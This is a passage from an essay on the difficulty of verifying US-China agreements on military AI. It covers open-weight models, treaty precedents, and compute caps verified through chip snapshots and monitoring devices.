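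Inspectors usually trace a weapon from its maker to its user. They may be unable to do this with an open-weight model, because the user never has to contact the developer. An inspection of Alibaba would find nothing about a PLA unit that had downloaded Qwen, and no later agreement could recall the copies.

Military-civil fusion also makes inspections hard to agree on. If any Chinese laboratory or factory might work for the PLA, American negotiators would want access to all of them, and Beijing would see that as industrial espionage. China could demand the same access to the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, and those companies would object just as strongly.

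Earlier treaties faced the same problem with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of commercial plants. It works better because members declare their plants in advance and inspectors can take samples to test for particular chemicals. Inspectors can't test for military AI in the same way, because the same image-recognition model can guide a delivery robot or a missile.

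AI could make some of this checking easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might help monitor arms agreements, and in September 2025 Trump told the UN that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. Software could compare satellite images, customs records and purchasing notices faster than analysts can, but it could only detect activity that left traces in those sources.

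### Limits on compute

Compute is the easiest ingredient of advanced AI to count, because only a few companies make the best chips and satellite images can show a large data centre's cooling equipment, as they did at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

An agreement might cap the largest training run or require notice before one starts. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described in 2023 how inspectors could enforce a rule of this kind:

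1. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records of the data and steps that produced the model.
3. Inspectors visit a sample of chips, and check that the snapshots match the records by repeating parts of the training.
4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

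The number of chips to check would be manageable. If a site had 100,000 chips and its owner used 1,000 of them for forbidden training, a random check of about 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000.

Finding undeclared sites is much harder than checking declared ones. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 would need roughly 14 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. The governments would also have to start with an incomplete list of chips, because nobody knows how many smugglers have already brought into China. A government that cheated could train a model across several small sites, or find a method that achieved the same result with less compute.

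Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in a 2025 study led by RAND researchers, identified six largely independent ways to make cheating harder without exposing everything inside a data centre. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all the approaches in use at once. But the researchers say many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them.

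Separate monitoring devices may suit China and the United States better than monitoring features built into the chips, because each government would suspect a back door in the other country's chips, such as those from Nvidia or Huawei. The two countries could design a simple monitor together and take random units apart to check them. Whistleblowers seem a weaker safeguard in China, where revealing a military secret can bring a very long prison sentence or death.

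The two countries would find it harder to agree on the terms of a compute limit than to develop the technology to verify it. An equal cap low enough to restrain both would eliminate most of the United States' lead in compute, and a cap proportional to current capacity would make China's disadvantage permanent. The United States already uses export controls to try to preserve its lead, so Beijing would probably want them relaxed in return for any limit.

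Compute limits would not affect most military AI, because drones and staff software need little compute. The limits could slow the training of frontier models and perhaps restrict very large teams of cyber agents.
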